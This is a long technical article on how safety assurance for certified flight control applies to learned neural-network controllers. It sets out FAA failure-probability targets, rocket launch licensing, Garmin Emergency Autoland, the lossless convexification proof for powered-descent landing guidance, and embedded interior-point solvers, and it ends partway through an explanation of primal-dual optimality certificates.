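# What certified autonomous flight control teaches about assuring learned controllers

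## Flight control, learned controllers and what it means to assure them

Flight control is the continuous adjustment of an aircraft's or rocket's engines and moving surfaces to keep it on a safe path. Software has done much of this work for decades, and some of it now acts when no human can step in. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence gathered before use, that such a system meets its safety requirements. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, uses the word in nearly the same sense, to cover everything that gives "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Certification is a narrower term for a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment complies with the airworthiness rules.

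Both practices developed around software that engineers could design and explain piece by piece. Learned controllers come from training instead, and the usual evidence does not obviously apply to them.

### Navigation, guidance and control

When a rocket booster lands on a pad using its own engine, its navigation software estimates position and velocity from the sensors. Guidance plans a path from there to the pad, in practice a schedule of how hard to thrust and in what direction until the booster is at rest on the ground. Control adjusts the throttle and swivels the engine to keep the booster on that path despite gusts and an engine that never performs exactly as modelled.

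On most space missions, engineers compute the guidance plan on the ground well before launch, and the vehicle only tracks it. *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2023) points out that a vehicle that has drifted off its path may do better on a new path than by returning to the old one. The vehicle could instead replan on board. For a landing, engineers call this powered descent guidance, the onboard computation of a thrust plan that brings a rocket or lander to rest at a target. Limited onboard computing power and doubts about whether numerical solvers will always return an answer have held back onboard replanning in space.

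Whatever the method, the controller works in a loop. Its command changes the vehicle's motion, and the sensors measure the new motion and feed it back to the controller, so errors can grow. Suppose the booster is 1,000 metres up and falling at 100 metres per second. To stop exactly at the ground, it must slow at a steady v²/2h, or 5 metres per second squared. If it slows 5 per cent less than that for ten seconds, it will be 237.5 metres up and still falling at 52.5 metres per second. It must then slow at 5.8 metres per second squared to stop in time, 16 per cent more than originally planned, which is possible only if the engine has enough thrust to spare.

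This is why closed-loop verification, which proves properties of how the controller and vehicle interact over time, is more valuable than proof about the controller's outputs alone, though it is also much harder.

### Controllers that come from training

A learned controller is one whose mapping from measurements to commands was set by training. It is usually a neural network with fixed weights. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Such networks can be tiny. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, trained some at the European Space Agency with three hidden layers of 32 units. For a fuel-saving landing, the network has seven inputs (three for position,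 three for velocity and one for mass), four outputs (one for throttle and three for thrust direction) and 2,500 adjustable values.

One network of this kind replaces both guidance and control and tracks no reference path. The vehicle's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) covers gravity and the vehicle's existing motion, and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. The network computes u directly from x in a single pass, which replaces solving an optimisation problem in flight.

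There are two main ways to find the weights. One is imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, which trains the network to copy an expert. Here the expert is a numerical solver that runs on the ground and computes optimal trajectories. Holt and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of these trajectories and sampled each at 100 points, pairing the state at each point with the expert's command. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's command and the expert's. For the fuel-optimal tasks, they measured this difference as the squared error in throttle plus one minus the cosine of the angle between the two thrust directions.

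The method is stable and gives every output a reference answer to compare it with. But Izzo and colleagues describe how small errors can carry the vehicle into states that the training data didn't cover, where the closed loop may become unstable. One remedy is to collect the states that the network reaches, get the expert's command for each, and train again, but this requires many more expert solutions.

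In reinforcement learning, the network learns by controlling a simulated vehicle, without an expert. A formula scores what happens. This score is called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights to raise its expected total. The simulation can expose the network to disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise and misfiring thrusters. But the formula has to account for everything the designer wants, including a soft touchdown, low fuel use and respect for limits. Izzo and colleagues call the design of this formula problematic in most cases, and even when it works, it is often unclear what the trained network is optimal for.

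Holt and colleagues compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning on four simulated tasks, including landings on the asteroid Psyche and the comet 67P. Imitation reproduced the expert's behaviour more closely but inherited the gaps and flaws of the data set. Reinforcement learning coped better with random disturbances and sometimes improved on the trajectories of a poor expert. Performance is no longer the main doubt about such controllers, since reinforcement-trained networks have beaten human champions at drone racing, although crashes are acceptable in a race and not in passenger flight.

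The FAA roadmap separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, whose weights keep changing in flight. Engineers can examine a fixed network before use and again after each update. A network that keeps changing in flight has no final version to examine, and the FAA treats its assurance as a research topic. All the controllers discussed here have fixed weights.

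### How rare a failure has to be

Aviation regulators grade failures by their effect on the aeroplane and the people in it, whatever part broke. They call each such effect a failure condition, and the worse it is, the rarer it must be. For large transport aeroplanes the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these targets:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
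|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

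The last figure, one in a billion per flight hour, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Regulators set out to keep fatal accidents caused by aircraft systems below one in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause such an accident, an equal share of that risk for each is 10⁻⁹. The older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, divides the risk in the same way.

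Nobody can show a rate that low by flying. If a system runs for T hours without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/T. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead combine measured failure rates of parts with analysis of how the parts fit together. The FAA circular also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, which is why airliners have duplicated computers and hydraulic lines.

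Duplication does little to protect against design mistakes, because two computers running the same faulty program will make the same error. Software also does not wear out, so its mistakes have no natural failure rate to include in a reliability calculation. For complex systems, the FAA therefore relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which requires more evidence the worse a failure could be. A wrong command from a neural network is a design error too, because the hardware may be working perfectly while the function it computes is wrong for the aircraft's current state.

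### Aircraft are certified, rockets are licensed

In the United States, a booster that lands itself does not need software certified like an airliner's autopilot. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, mainly to protect the public. Since March 2026, a single set of rules, Part 450, has governed all of this licensing. The FAA (2026) lists SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Blue Origin's New Shepard among the vehicles that moved to it.

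The limits in Part 450, reproduced in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, apply to casualties among people on the ground. A launch may go ahead only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 1 in 10,000 and the risk to any one member of the public is at most one in a million. These limits are per launch and concern bystanders, so it makes no sense to compare their strictness with that of one in a billion per flight hour.

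An operator must identify any software that could endanger the public, whether by working as intended, by malfunctioning or by not working at all. The operator must then write safety requirements for that software and verify them, using independent testers for the most critical items. The standard is harm to the public, so a booster that misses its landing platform and falls into an empty, cleared stretch of sea may not breach any public-risk limit.

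Congress has barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board until 1 January 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page. Operators must tell crew and passengers in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying them. NASA does certify vehicles for its own astronauts, but under different laws and standards from those for aircraft. Ground Based Space Matters' *Space Safety Certifications* warns that passengers could easily miss this distinction.

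Convex landing guidance is the best-understood method of computing a powered landing. It turns the search for a thrust plan into a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global and for which reliable solution methods exist. Engineers have verified convex guidance software and flown it on rockets without certifying it under DO-178C. Mathematics and flight tests give strong reason to trust it, but no airworthiness authority has ruled on it.

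### Landing an aeroplane with no pilot

Some certified aircraft have functions that act on their own. Airliners have made automatic landings in fog since the 1960s, though with pilots watching. Garmin's Emergency Autoland needs no pilot. The FAA first approved it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried it, including two twin-engine jets approved that year.

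Any passenger can start the system with a button, and it can also start by itself when the pilot stops responding. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), the avionics then choose a suitable airport using terrain data and satellite weather, fly a GPS approach, flare, brake to a stop and shut down the engine, while sending automated radio messages to warn others. Engineers can write each step as a requirement and test it.

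The system was approved even though it does not do everything a pilot does. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, written for the first three approved models, it does not avoid other traffic, check for closed runways or respond to air traffic control. If the GPS signal fails, the aeroplane flies straight on until the signal returns. The system waits 25 seconds after its first distress call to give controllers time to move conflicting traffic, so the safety case depends partly on them. These limits would be hard to accept in routine flight, but in an emergency the alternative may be an aeroplane that nobody on board can land.

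The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They chose to leave the system engaged because of cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained fault, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The automated radio calls still reported "pilot incapacitation" because the system relies on a lack of pilot input, which also occurs when conscious pilots choose not to intervene.

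This was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is weak statistical evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. Confidence in Autoland has to come from the evidence Garmin and the FAA established beforehand, including requirements that reviewers can trace into the design, analysis of what happens when parts fail, and tests of each requirement.

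The first of these is already difficult with a trained network. The FAA roadmap notes that the implementation is "learned, rather than designed", so no chain of reasoning leads from what the aircraft must do to the value of any particular weight. Research is well under way, but *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still recommends new standards and certification processes for such software. Tests, proofs, redundancy and in-flight monitoring depend on that chain of reasoning to different degrees. Which of them still work when training, rather than a designer, has determined what the controller does?

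## How convex optimisation guarantees a powered-landing trajectory

Engineers can prove much before launch about the plans that convex landing guidance will compute in flight. The method comes from Mars exploration. Planners could predict Mars Pathfinder's landing site only to within an ellipse about 150 kilometres long, and for the later Mars Exploration Rovers the ellipse was 35 kilometres long. To land within a few hundred metres of a target, a lander has to plan its own final descent, because winds during the parachute phase make its position at release unpredictable.

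*Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization* (Blackmore, Açıkmeşe and Scharf, 2010) sets two requirements for this planner. Every plan it returns must respect hard limits on thrust and path. If such a plan exists, the planner must find it within seconds, because the lander is falling while it computes.

### The minimum-fuel landing problem

The method treats the lander as a single point with position r, mass m and engine thrust T. Position and thrust are vectors, and ‖T‖ is the strength of the thrust whatever its direction. The planner chooses the flight time and the thrust at every moment so as to minimise ∫‖T‖ dt, the total thrust over the flight, which is proportional to the fuel burned. The plan must meet these conditions:

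- Gravity g and thrust together set the acceleration: r″ = g + T/m.
- The engine burns fuel in proportion to its thrust: m′ = −α‖T‖, where α is a constant of the engine.
- Thrust stays between a minimum and a maximum: ρ₁ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ ρ₂, with ρ₁ above zero.
- The path stays inside a cone that widens upwards from the landing point. At any horizontal distance d from that point, the altitude must be at least d × tan γ, where γ is the glide-slope angle.
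- The lander starts with a full tank and its final mass is no less than its mass when empty.
- It starts from its current position and velocity, and ends at the target with zero velocity.

In Blackmore and colleagues' simulations, the lander weighs 1,905 kg, of which 400 kg is fuel, and its thrust can range from 4,972 to 13,260 newtons. At full thrust it burns about 6 kg of fuel a second, so the fuel lasts 67 seconds. The glide-slope angle is 4 degrees, so the lander must be at least 70 metres up when it is a kilometre from the landing site. This limit rules out very shallow approaches and paths that pass through the ground.

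Rocket engines have a minimum thrust because combustion becomes unstable when they are throttled too low. A lunar lander study, *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026), sets the minimum at 800 newtons to stay clear of a dead zone below 600 newtons. This limit causes most of the mathematical difficulty.

### Why a minimum thrust makes the problem non-convex

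A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely inside it. Suppose an engine can deliver between 2 and 8 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust in any direction in a plane. It can push with 2 kN to the left or 2 kN to the right, but it cannot deliver zero thrust, which is halfway between them. The available thrusts form a ring, which is therefore not convex. Without the lower limit, they would form a solid disc, which is convex.

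Every local optimum of a convex problem is global, so a solver can keep improving a plan until no nearby plan is better and know that it has found the best one overall. If the set of allowed plans has a hole in it, the solver may stop at the best plan on one side and miss a better one on the other. *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021) explains that general methods for non-convex problems are not guaranteed to find a solution or to show that none exists.

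Engineers had the simpler option of using a formula that ignores the limits and then rejecting any plan that breaks them. According to Blackmore and colleagues, this makes the region from which the lander can reach its target at least ten times smaller.

### Relaxing the thrust limits

Lossless convexification replaces a non-convex problem with a convex one whose optimal solution provably solves the original as well. For the landing problem, it introduces one extra quantity, a slack variable Γ, which the planner also chooses at every moment. The thrust limits become

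‖T‖ ≤ Γ and ρ₁ ≤ Γ ≤ ρ₂,

the fuel equation becomes m′ = −αΓ, and the planner minimises ∫Γ dt. In effect, Γ is the thrust for which the lander burns fuel and T is the thrust that it receives. Only Γ has a minimum now, and T can have any strength from zero up to Γ. If we plot Γ as height above the plane of possible thrusts, the ring turns into a solid cone with its tip cut off, and this shape is convex.

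The relaxed problem permits plans that no engine could carry out. With thrust limits of 2 and 8 kN, a plan may set Γ to 2 kN and T to 1 kN, so that the lander burns enough fuel for 2 kN of thrust but gets only 1 kN. The method is sound only if such a plan is never the one that uses the least fuel.

### Why the best relaxed plan obeys the real limits

If a plan at some moment burns enough fuel for 2 kN of thrust but delivers only 1 kN, it could deliver another 1 kN without burning more fuel at that moment. If extra thrust in some direction would save fuel later, adding it would improve the plan, so the plan is not optimal. The only exception is when no direction of extra thrust would save fuel later. The proof shows that in an optimal plan this can happen for an instant at most.

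The proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal plan must satisfy. The principle assigns each part of the lander's state a costate, which measures how much a small change in that part would affect the best achievable result. Let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the costates of position, velocity and mass. At each moment, the optimal thrust T must maximise a sum called the Hamiltonian, in which T appears only in the term λ₂·T/m. Unless λ₂ is zero, the best T points along λ₂ and has the largest magnitude Γ permits, so ‖T‖ = Γ. Since Γ is within the thrust limits, ‖T‖ is too.

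It remains to show that λ₂ is almost never zero:

1. Gravity is constant, so λ₁ is constant too, and λ₂ changes at the steady rate −λ₁. A quantity that changes steadily is either zero throughout or zero at one instant at most.
2. Suppose that λ₂ is zero throughout. Then λ₁ is zero as well. The price of mass, λ₃, changes only when λ₂ is non-zero, so it stays constant, and it must equal zero at the end because the problem does not fix the final mass.
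3. The problem does not fix the flight time either, and this requires the Hamiltonian to be zero at the end. With all three prices at zero, all that remains of it is Γ multiplied by the weight on fuel. Γ is at least ρ₁, which is above zero, so the weight on fuel must be zero.
4. The maximum principle forbids the prices and the weight on fuel from all being zero together. So λ₂ is not zero throughout.

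One instant of weak thrust has no effect on the motion. The same reasoning shows that the optimal thrust is always at its minimum or maximum. In a 75-second Mars landing that Malyuta and colleagues computed, the engine runs at minimum thrust from about 40 to 70 seconds. The relaxed problem allowed weaker thrust throughout that period, but the thrust in the solution never fell below the minimum.

Every plan that satisfies the real limits is also a relaxed plan, with Γ equal to ‖T‖, so the best relaxed plan is at least as good as the best real one. The best relaxed plan also satisfies the real limits, so it is the best real plan.

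### When the path touches the glide slope

The argument so far does not include the glide-slope cone. When the path touches the cone's boundary, λ₁ can jump, and λ₂ then no longer follows one straight line throughout the flight. Blackmore and colleagues proved that the result still holds if the path touches the boundary at most once before landing, but their proof does not apply if the path slides along the boundary for some time.

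An earlier version of the proof, published by Açıkmeşe and Ploen in 2007, omitted any such condition. The 2010 paper pointed out the omission and repaired it. A proof can be wrong or incomplete like any other engineering work, although this gap seems to have mattered little in practice. Across a wide range of starting conditions, every Mars landing that Blackmore and colleagues computed touched the cone at most once. They could construct cases in which the path ran along the cone, and even those respected the thrust limits, although no theorem guaranteed that they would.

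A later theorem, given by Malyuta and colleagues, loosens the condition to permit any number of separate, momentary touches. Designers can test before flight whether the path could stay on the cone's surface for longer. The optimal thrust is always at its minimum or maximum, so the path cannot stay on the surface if, at every permitted tilt, the minimum is too weak to balance gravity perpendicular to the surface and the maximum is too strong.

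Each added constraint needs its own check of this kind. For example, a limit on how far the thrust may tilt from the vertical preserves the guarantee only if the model includes the planet's rotation and the rotation axis is not vertical at the landing site. A cap on speed preserves the guarantee if the lander reaches the cap only momentarily.

### From equations to a problem a computer can solve

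The relaxed problem is still not convex, because the acceleration depends on T/m and the mass changes as fuel burns. A convex problem may contain equations only if they are linear. Three new variables achieve this:

u = T/m, σ = Γ/m and z = ln m.

The logarithm of mass, z = ln m, makes the fuel equation linear, because its rate of change is z′ = m′/m = −ασ. The equation of motion becomes r″ = g + u, which is also linear. Dividing the condition ‖T‖ ≤ Γ by m gives ‖u‖ ≤ σ, which is convex.

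The substitution moves the difficulty into the limits on Γ, which become ρ₁e^(−z) ≤ σ ≤ ρ₂e^(−z). The curve e^(−z) bends upwards, so the region below it is not convex. The method replaces the upper curve with a straight line that touches it and the lower curve with a parabola:

ρ₁e^(−z₀)[1 − (z − z₀) + ½(z − z₀)²] ≤ σ ≤ ρ₂e^(−z₀)[1 − (z − z₀)].

Here z₀ is the logarithm of the mass the lander would have if it had flown at full thrust since the start. The true mass is never lower than that, and for every mass at or above it, the approximate limits lie slightly inside the true ones. Any plan that satisfies the approximate limits therefore satisfies the true ones too, though the lander loses a little performance. If the Mars lander has flown at minimum thrust for 40 seconds, the approximation lowers its maximum thrust from 13,260 to about 13,210 newtons.

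The planner then divides the flight into equal time steps. At each time point it chooses four numbers, three for u and one for σ, and joins the values at neighbouring points with straight lines. Because the equations of motion are linear, matrix multiplication gives the position, velocity and log mass at every point from these numbers. With 55 points, as in Blackmore and colleagues' examples, the planner must find 220 numbers.

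The result is a second-order cone program, a convex problem in which each constraint is either linear or limits the length of a vector to at most the value of a linear expression. An interior-point method solves it, and engineers know beforehand an upper bound on the number of iterations.

This calculation uses a fixed flight time, because treating it as another unknown would make the problem non-convex. An outer search therefore solves the problem repeatedly for different flight times, narrowing the range by the same proportion each time. The search is certain to find the best flight time only if the objective value falls to a single minimum and then rises as flight time increases.

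Blackmore and colleagues supported this assumption with simulations but did not prove it. In 100 random cases where the target was out of reach, the search's flight time was wrong by at most 1.8 per cent. The guarantee of a global optimum therefore strictly holds only for each flight time separately.

### What changes when time comes in steps

The proof of losslessness treats time as continuous, but the computer solves a version with discrete time steps, and Luo, Echigo and Açıkmeşe (2024) showed in *Revisiting Lossless Convexification* that losslessness can fail there. They planned a 60-second descent for a 1,000 kg Moon lander, starting 5 kilometres up and falling at 50 metres per second, with thrust limited to between 2,250 and 6,000 newtons. With ten time steps, the thrust in the optimal relaxed plan fell below the minimum at one of them. With shorter time steps, some plans had one violation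 and others had none.

In the stepped problem, thrust can fall below the minimum only at steps where a push in any direction has no value, and the dynamics limit how many such steps there can be. Luo and colleagues proved that, after an arbitrarily small change to the dynamics, the number is at most one less than the number of state variables. So a lander with three position and three velocity variables can have at most five violations, however many steps the plan has. Five violations would be half of a ten-step plan but less than 2 per cent of a 300-step plan.

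The small change to the dynamics handles contrived cases. Luo and colleagues built one with three state variables and three violations, and altering a single entry in the dynamics by 10⁻⁷ reduced the violations to two. They do not expect engineers to need this change in practice. To remove the violations themselves, engineers can simply raise any thrust that is too weak to the minimum. The lander then slightly misses the planned end point, by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the steps.

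This theorem assumes linear dynamics, constant thrust limits and no glide-slope cone, so it covers a simpler problem than the full Mars landing. *Discrete-Time Lossless Convexification for Pointing Constraints* (Luo, Spada and Açıkmeşe, 2025) extended it to limits on the direction of thrust.

A more serious failure occurs when the flight time is fixed and too long. Given 200 seconds for the same descent to the Moon, the relaxed plan fell below the minimum thrust at every point. In that time, the lander can reach its end point with Γ at its minimum throughout. Fuel use is then as low as it can go, and more thrust at any moment would not reduce it. The plan that burns fuel for 2 kN and delivers 1 kN is therefore optimal. The continuous proof avoids this case because it leaves the flight time free, which step 3 relied on.

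Luo and colleagues solved the problem by holding the engine at minimum thrust for the first part of the flight and optimising only the rest. Their algorithm set the switch at 98.4 seconds, after which one violation remained. For continuous time, Malyuta and colleagues cite a theorem by Kunhippurayil and colleagues that, for landings with a fixed flight time and no path constraints, the relaxation is lossless if the flight time lies between the shortest possible and the one that uses the least fuel. The outer search tries longer times before finding the best one, so it makes sense to compare the thrust in the final plan with the true minimum, which takes one comparison per time point.

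Even that comparison can miss violations between the points. Suppose the thrust is 2 kN at two neighbouring points but its direction differs by 60 degrees. Halfway along the straight line between the two vectors, the thrust is only 1.73 kN. *Submillisecond Sequential Convex Optimization for Powered Landing via Dynamics Condensation and xPIPG* (2026) reports violations of this kind that appeared only when the plan was sampled on a finer grid than the solver's.

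### When the target is out of reach

If no plan meets all the conditions, for instance because the lander has too little fuel, the problem is infeasible. A convex solver then returns a certificate of infeasibility, rather than continuing to search or returning a poor plan. The certificate is a set of numbers that can be used to combine the conditions into a contradiction, and other software can check it.

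Blackmore and colleagues simulated two landings that differ only in starting velocity. In the first, the lander starts 1,500 metres up and about 2,060 metres from the target, falling at 75 metres per second and moving mostly away from the target at 100. It can still reach the target, using 399.4 of its 400 kg of fuel. The second adds 40 metres per second of sideways velocity. That landing would take at least 414 kg of fuel, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

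The infeasibility report is correct but does not help a lander that is already falling. The lander may still be able to land safely somewhere else, and Blackmore and colleagues' method finds the safe site nearest the target by solving two convex problems in turn.

It first drops the requirement to land at the target and minimises the distance between the target and the landing point, using the relaxed thrust limits. The tip of the glide-slope cone moves with the landing point. This calculation gives the minimum distance, D, but its thrust plan may be impossible to fly. The proof of losslessness does not apply because the objective no longer includes fuel, so a plan can waste fuel without worsening the result as long as enough remains.

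The method then minimises fuel while requiring the lander to land within D of the target. Fuel is the objective again, so the proof applies, subject to the same condition on touching the cone, and the plan stays within the real thrust limits. No real plan can land closer than D, because the relaxed problem includes every real plan. The second plan therefore lands as close as physically possible and uses the least fuel of any plan that does. In the simulated case, the lander lands safely 404 metres from the target with an empty tank.

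Solving for distance first and fuel second avoids having to decide how many metres a kilogram of fuel is worth. Minimising a weighted sum of the two in a single calculation would require that decision, and the chosen weight would affect where the lander comes down.

The nearest point may be a bad place to land, because the equations treat the ground as a flat plane and contain no information about rocks or slopes. If even the first calculation is infeasible, the lander cannot make a soft landing anywhere on that plane. The planner's result is correct in that case, but the vehicle still needs a fallback.

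### What the method guarantees and what it assumes

Four guarantees come with the method, each with a limit:

| Guarantee | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | For a given flight time, no other plan within the approximated limits uses less fuel, to the accuracy of the solver | The choice of flight time relies on a single minimum that simulations support |
| Constraint satisfaction | The plan meets the thrust limits, glide slope, fuel supply and end conditions | Thrust may be too low at a few time points, and limits may fail between points |
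| Bounded number of steps | For a given accuracy, engineers know the maximum number of solver iterations in advance | The time this takes depends on the code, the computer and how many flight times the search tries |
| Explicit report of infeasibility | If no plan exists, the solver reports it | The solver may miss a real plan that needs the last fraction of a per cent of thrust |

All of this applies to a mathematical model of the lander, which differs from the real vehicle. The solver treats the estimated position, velocity and mass as exact. In the landing that used 399.4 kg of fuel, the remaining 0.6 kg could change the lander's velocity by only about 0.9 metres per second. A navigation error of that size could make an unreachable target look reachable, and the solver would return a plan that is optimal for the wrong starting point.

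The guarantee also covers only the plan, not the flight. An optimal plan spends much of its time at maximum thrust, so if that maximum is the engine's true limit, the controller tracking the plan has no thrust left for corrections. The plan for Luo and colleagues' Moon lander uses 30 to 80 per cent of the engine's full thrust, which leaves the top fifth available. The vehicle can also replan from its latest estimated state, but showing whether repeated planning keeps it safe requires closed-loop verification, because the theorems cover only a single plan.

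The model also assumes that the lander can turn much faster than its path changes, that gravity is constant, that the engine is equally efficient at every thrust level and that there is no air resistance. These simplifications are reasonable for the last kilometre or two above Mars or the Moon.

On Earth, aerodynamic forces are too large to ignore. *Engineerable Onboard Guidance Based on Successive Convex Programming for Powered Landing* (Zhuo, Song and Liu, 2026) describes a planner for a returning booster that includes these forces, along with an engine whose efficiency changes with thrust. Lossless convexification can't handle this problem in a single step, so the engineers, who work at the Chinese rocket company Galactic Energy, use successive convex programming. This method starts from a trial path, replaces the curved relationships with straight-line approximations near that path, solves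 the resulting convex problem and repeats the process from the new path.

Each convex problem in the sequence keeps its guarantees, but the sequence as a whole has weaker ones. Malyuta and colleagues explain that the sequence can find a plan that is only locally optimal, and that even a well-designed version can stop at a plan that breaks the original constraints.

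## Solvers, verified code and flight tests of convex landing guidance

The proofs about convex landing plans help a lander only if its computer finds the solution in time and its code is correct. The convex planners that have flown use interior-point methods.

### One step of an interior-point method

An optimal plan usually presses against some of its limits, and the hard part is finding out which ones. An interior-point method starts inside all the limits and adds a penalty to the objective, called a barrier, that rises to infinity as the plan approaches any of them. Suppose that we want the smallest x that is at least 2. The method minimises

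t·x − ln(x − 2),

where the logarithm supplies the barrier and t is the weight on the real objective. The minimum is at x = 2 + 1/t, so the answer is 2.1 for t = 10 and 2.001 for t = 1,000. As t grows, these minima follow a curve called the central path, which ends at the true optimum.

Davy, Feron and colleagues (2018) set out a simple version in *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control*. Each iteration raises t a little, which moves the minimum slightly further along the path, and then takes one Newton step towards the new minimum. To take this step, the algorithm approximates the penalised objective near the current point by a quadratic bowl and moves to the bottom of the bowl, which it finds by solving a set of linear equations. The approximation is good only near the minimum, so t must not rise too fast.

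### Thousands of steps in theory, about ten in practice

This limit on t determines the bound on the number of steps. Let ν be the number of constraints, with each second-order cone counting twice. Davy and colleagues rely on a proof by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. One choice of constants that it allows raises t at each iteration by a factor of at least

1 + (5/36) / (1/9 + √ν).

The remaining error is about ν/t, so it shrinks by the same factor.

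Dueri (2018), in *Real-time Optimization in Aerospace Systems*, tested a landing problem with 263 linear constraints and 35 cones. That makes ν equal to 333 and the factor 1.007565. Shrinking the error a billionfold then takes at most about

ln(10⁹) / ln(1.007565) ≈ 2,750 iterations.

Quadrupling the constraints would roughly double this number, because it grows with the square root of the constraint count. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds about 305 iterations.

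In the easier cases, Dueri's solver needed 11. The bound allows for the worst possible problem and keeps every step short enough to be safe on it. Dueri's solver takes much longer steps:

1. It computes a trial step aimed straight at the optimum, ignoring the central path.
2. It works out how far it could follow the trial step without breaking a limit, and how much the error would fall.
3. It computes a corrected step, which allows for curvature and steers back towards the path. The more the trial step would have reduced the error, the less it steers back.
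4. It follows the corrected step for at most 99.5 per cent of the distance to the nearest limit.

Factorising a large matrix takes more computation than any other part of the solver's work. The solver does it only once per iteration because both steps use the same matrix.

Nesterov's bound holds for an algorithm that stays close to the central path. Dueri notes that the solver could shorten its steps to ensure this, but left that limit out because landing problems converged reliably without it. Confidence that the solver will need about ten iterations therefore comes from testing. The algorithm has solved millions of landing problems in simulation since 2007. If a million random cases run without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for such cases is below about three in a million.

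The theoretical bound would make a poor deadline in any case. On a flight processor, Dueri's solver took at least 0.4 seconds for 11 iterations. At that pace, the bound of 2,750 iterations would take at least 100 seconds, while the shortest possible flight in the test lasted 42 seconds.

### Code written for one problem

A general-purpose solver accepts problems of any size and structure, so it has to reserve memory as it runs and work out which entries in its large, mostly zero matrices are non-zero. A lander solves the same problem each time with a different position, velocity and mass, so the matrices stay the same size and can have non-zero entries only in the same places.

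Dueri, Zhang and Açıkmeşe (2014), in *Automated Custom Code Generation for Embedded, Real-time Second Order Cone Programming*, used this to generate a separate solver for each kind of problem. On the ground, their software solves one example, records which non-zero numbers are multiplied together, and writes a line of C code for each multiplication. The finished solver uses a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot run out during a descent. It also has few branches, the points where a program can take different paths, so testers have fewer paths to exercise when they measure code coverage.

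The drawback is that the code is long. For problems with about 2,000 variables, the custom solver is no faster than the general one, because its instructions no longer fit in the processor's fast memory. Dueri recommends the method for up to about 1,000 variables, and the rocket landings it guided used about 750. Sprague reports in *Onboard decision-making record* that a later NASA landing solver, developed with the same university group, had more than 600,000 lines. Nobody can sensibly review that much code line by line, so its users must rely on the generator and on tests.

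Dueri measured the speed of a custom solver on a 200 MHz radiation-hardened processor of the type that NASA's Curiosity rover used to land on Mars. Dueri ran a 403-variable problem 25 times for each of 100 flight times, some too short for any landing to be possible. The solver took between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds, and repeated runs differed from their average by less than 1 per cent. Scaling a desktop computer's run time by clock speed had predicted only 0.05 seconds, so engineers need to measure run times on the flight hardware.

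Showing that no plan existed could take 50 per cent longer than finding a plan that was barely possible. A lander's computer also has other work to do, and with 25 to 30 per cent of the processor available, the average solution would take about 2.5 seconds. Dueri considers this fast enough for use on board, but each solution covers only one flight time, so a search that tried ten would take about 25 seconds.

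Customisation made the solver only 16 per cent faster on this processor, partly because Dueri could not use the compiler's strongest optimisation setting. On a desktop computer, customisation roughly doubled the speed for small problems. Fixed memory and predictable behaviour may therefore matter more in flight than the added speed.

### Checking the answer after computing it

Every convex problem of this type has a companion called its dual. The original, or primal, problem is to find the plan that minimizes a quantity such as fuel, and the dual is to find the highest provable lower limit on that quantity for any plan. Suppose that two thrusters must deliver 10 kilonewtons between them during a short burn. One uses 2 kg of fuel per kilonewton and the other 3 kg. A plan that uses only the first thruster burns 20 kg. Neither thruster can supply a kilonewton for less than 2 kg, so no plan can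 burn less than 20 kg. This proves that the plan is optimal, regardless of how it was found.

In general, the primal problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b, with x inside the allowed cones. The dual is to maximise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy + s = c, with s inside the same cones. For any x, y and s that meet these conditions,

cᵀx − bᵀy = xᵀs ≥ 0.

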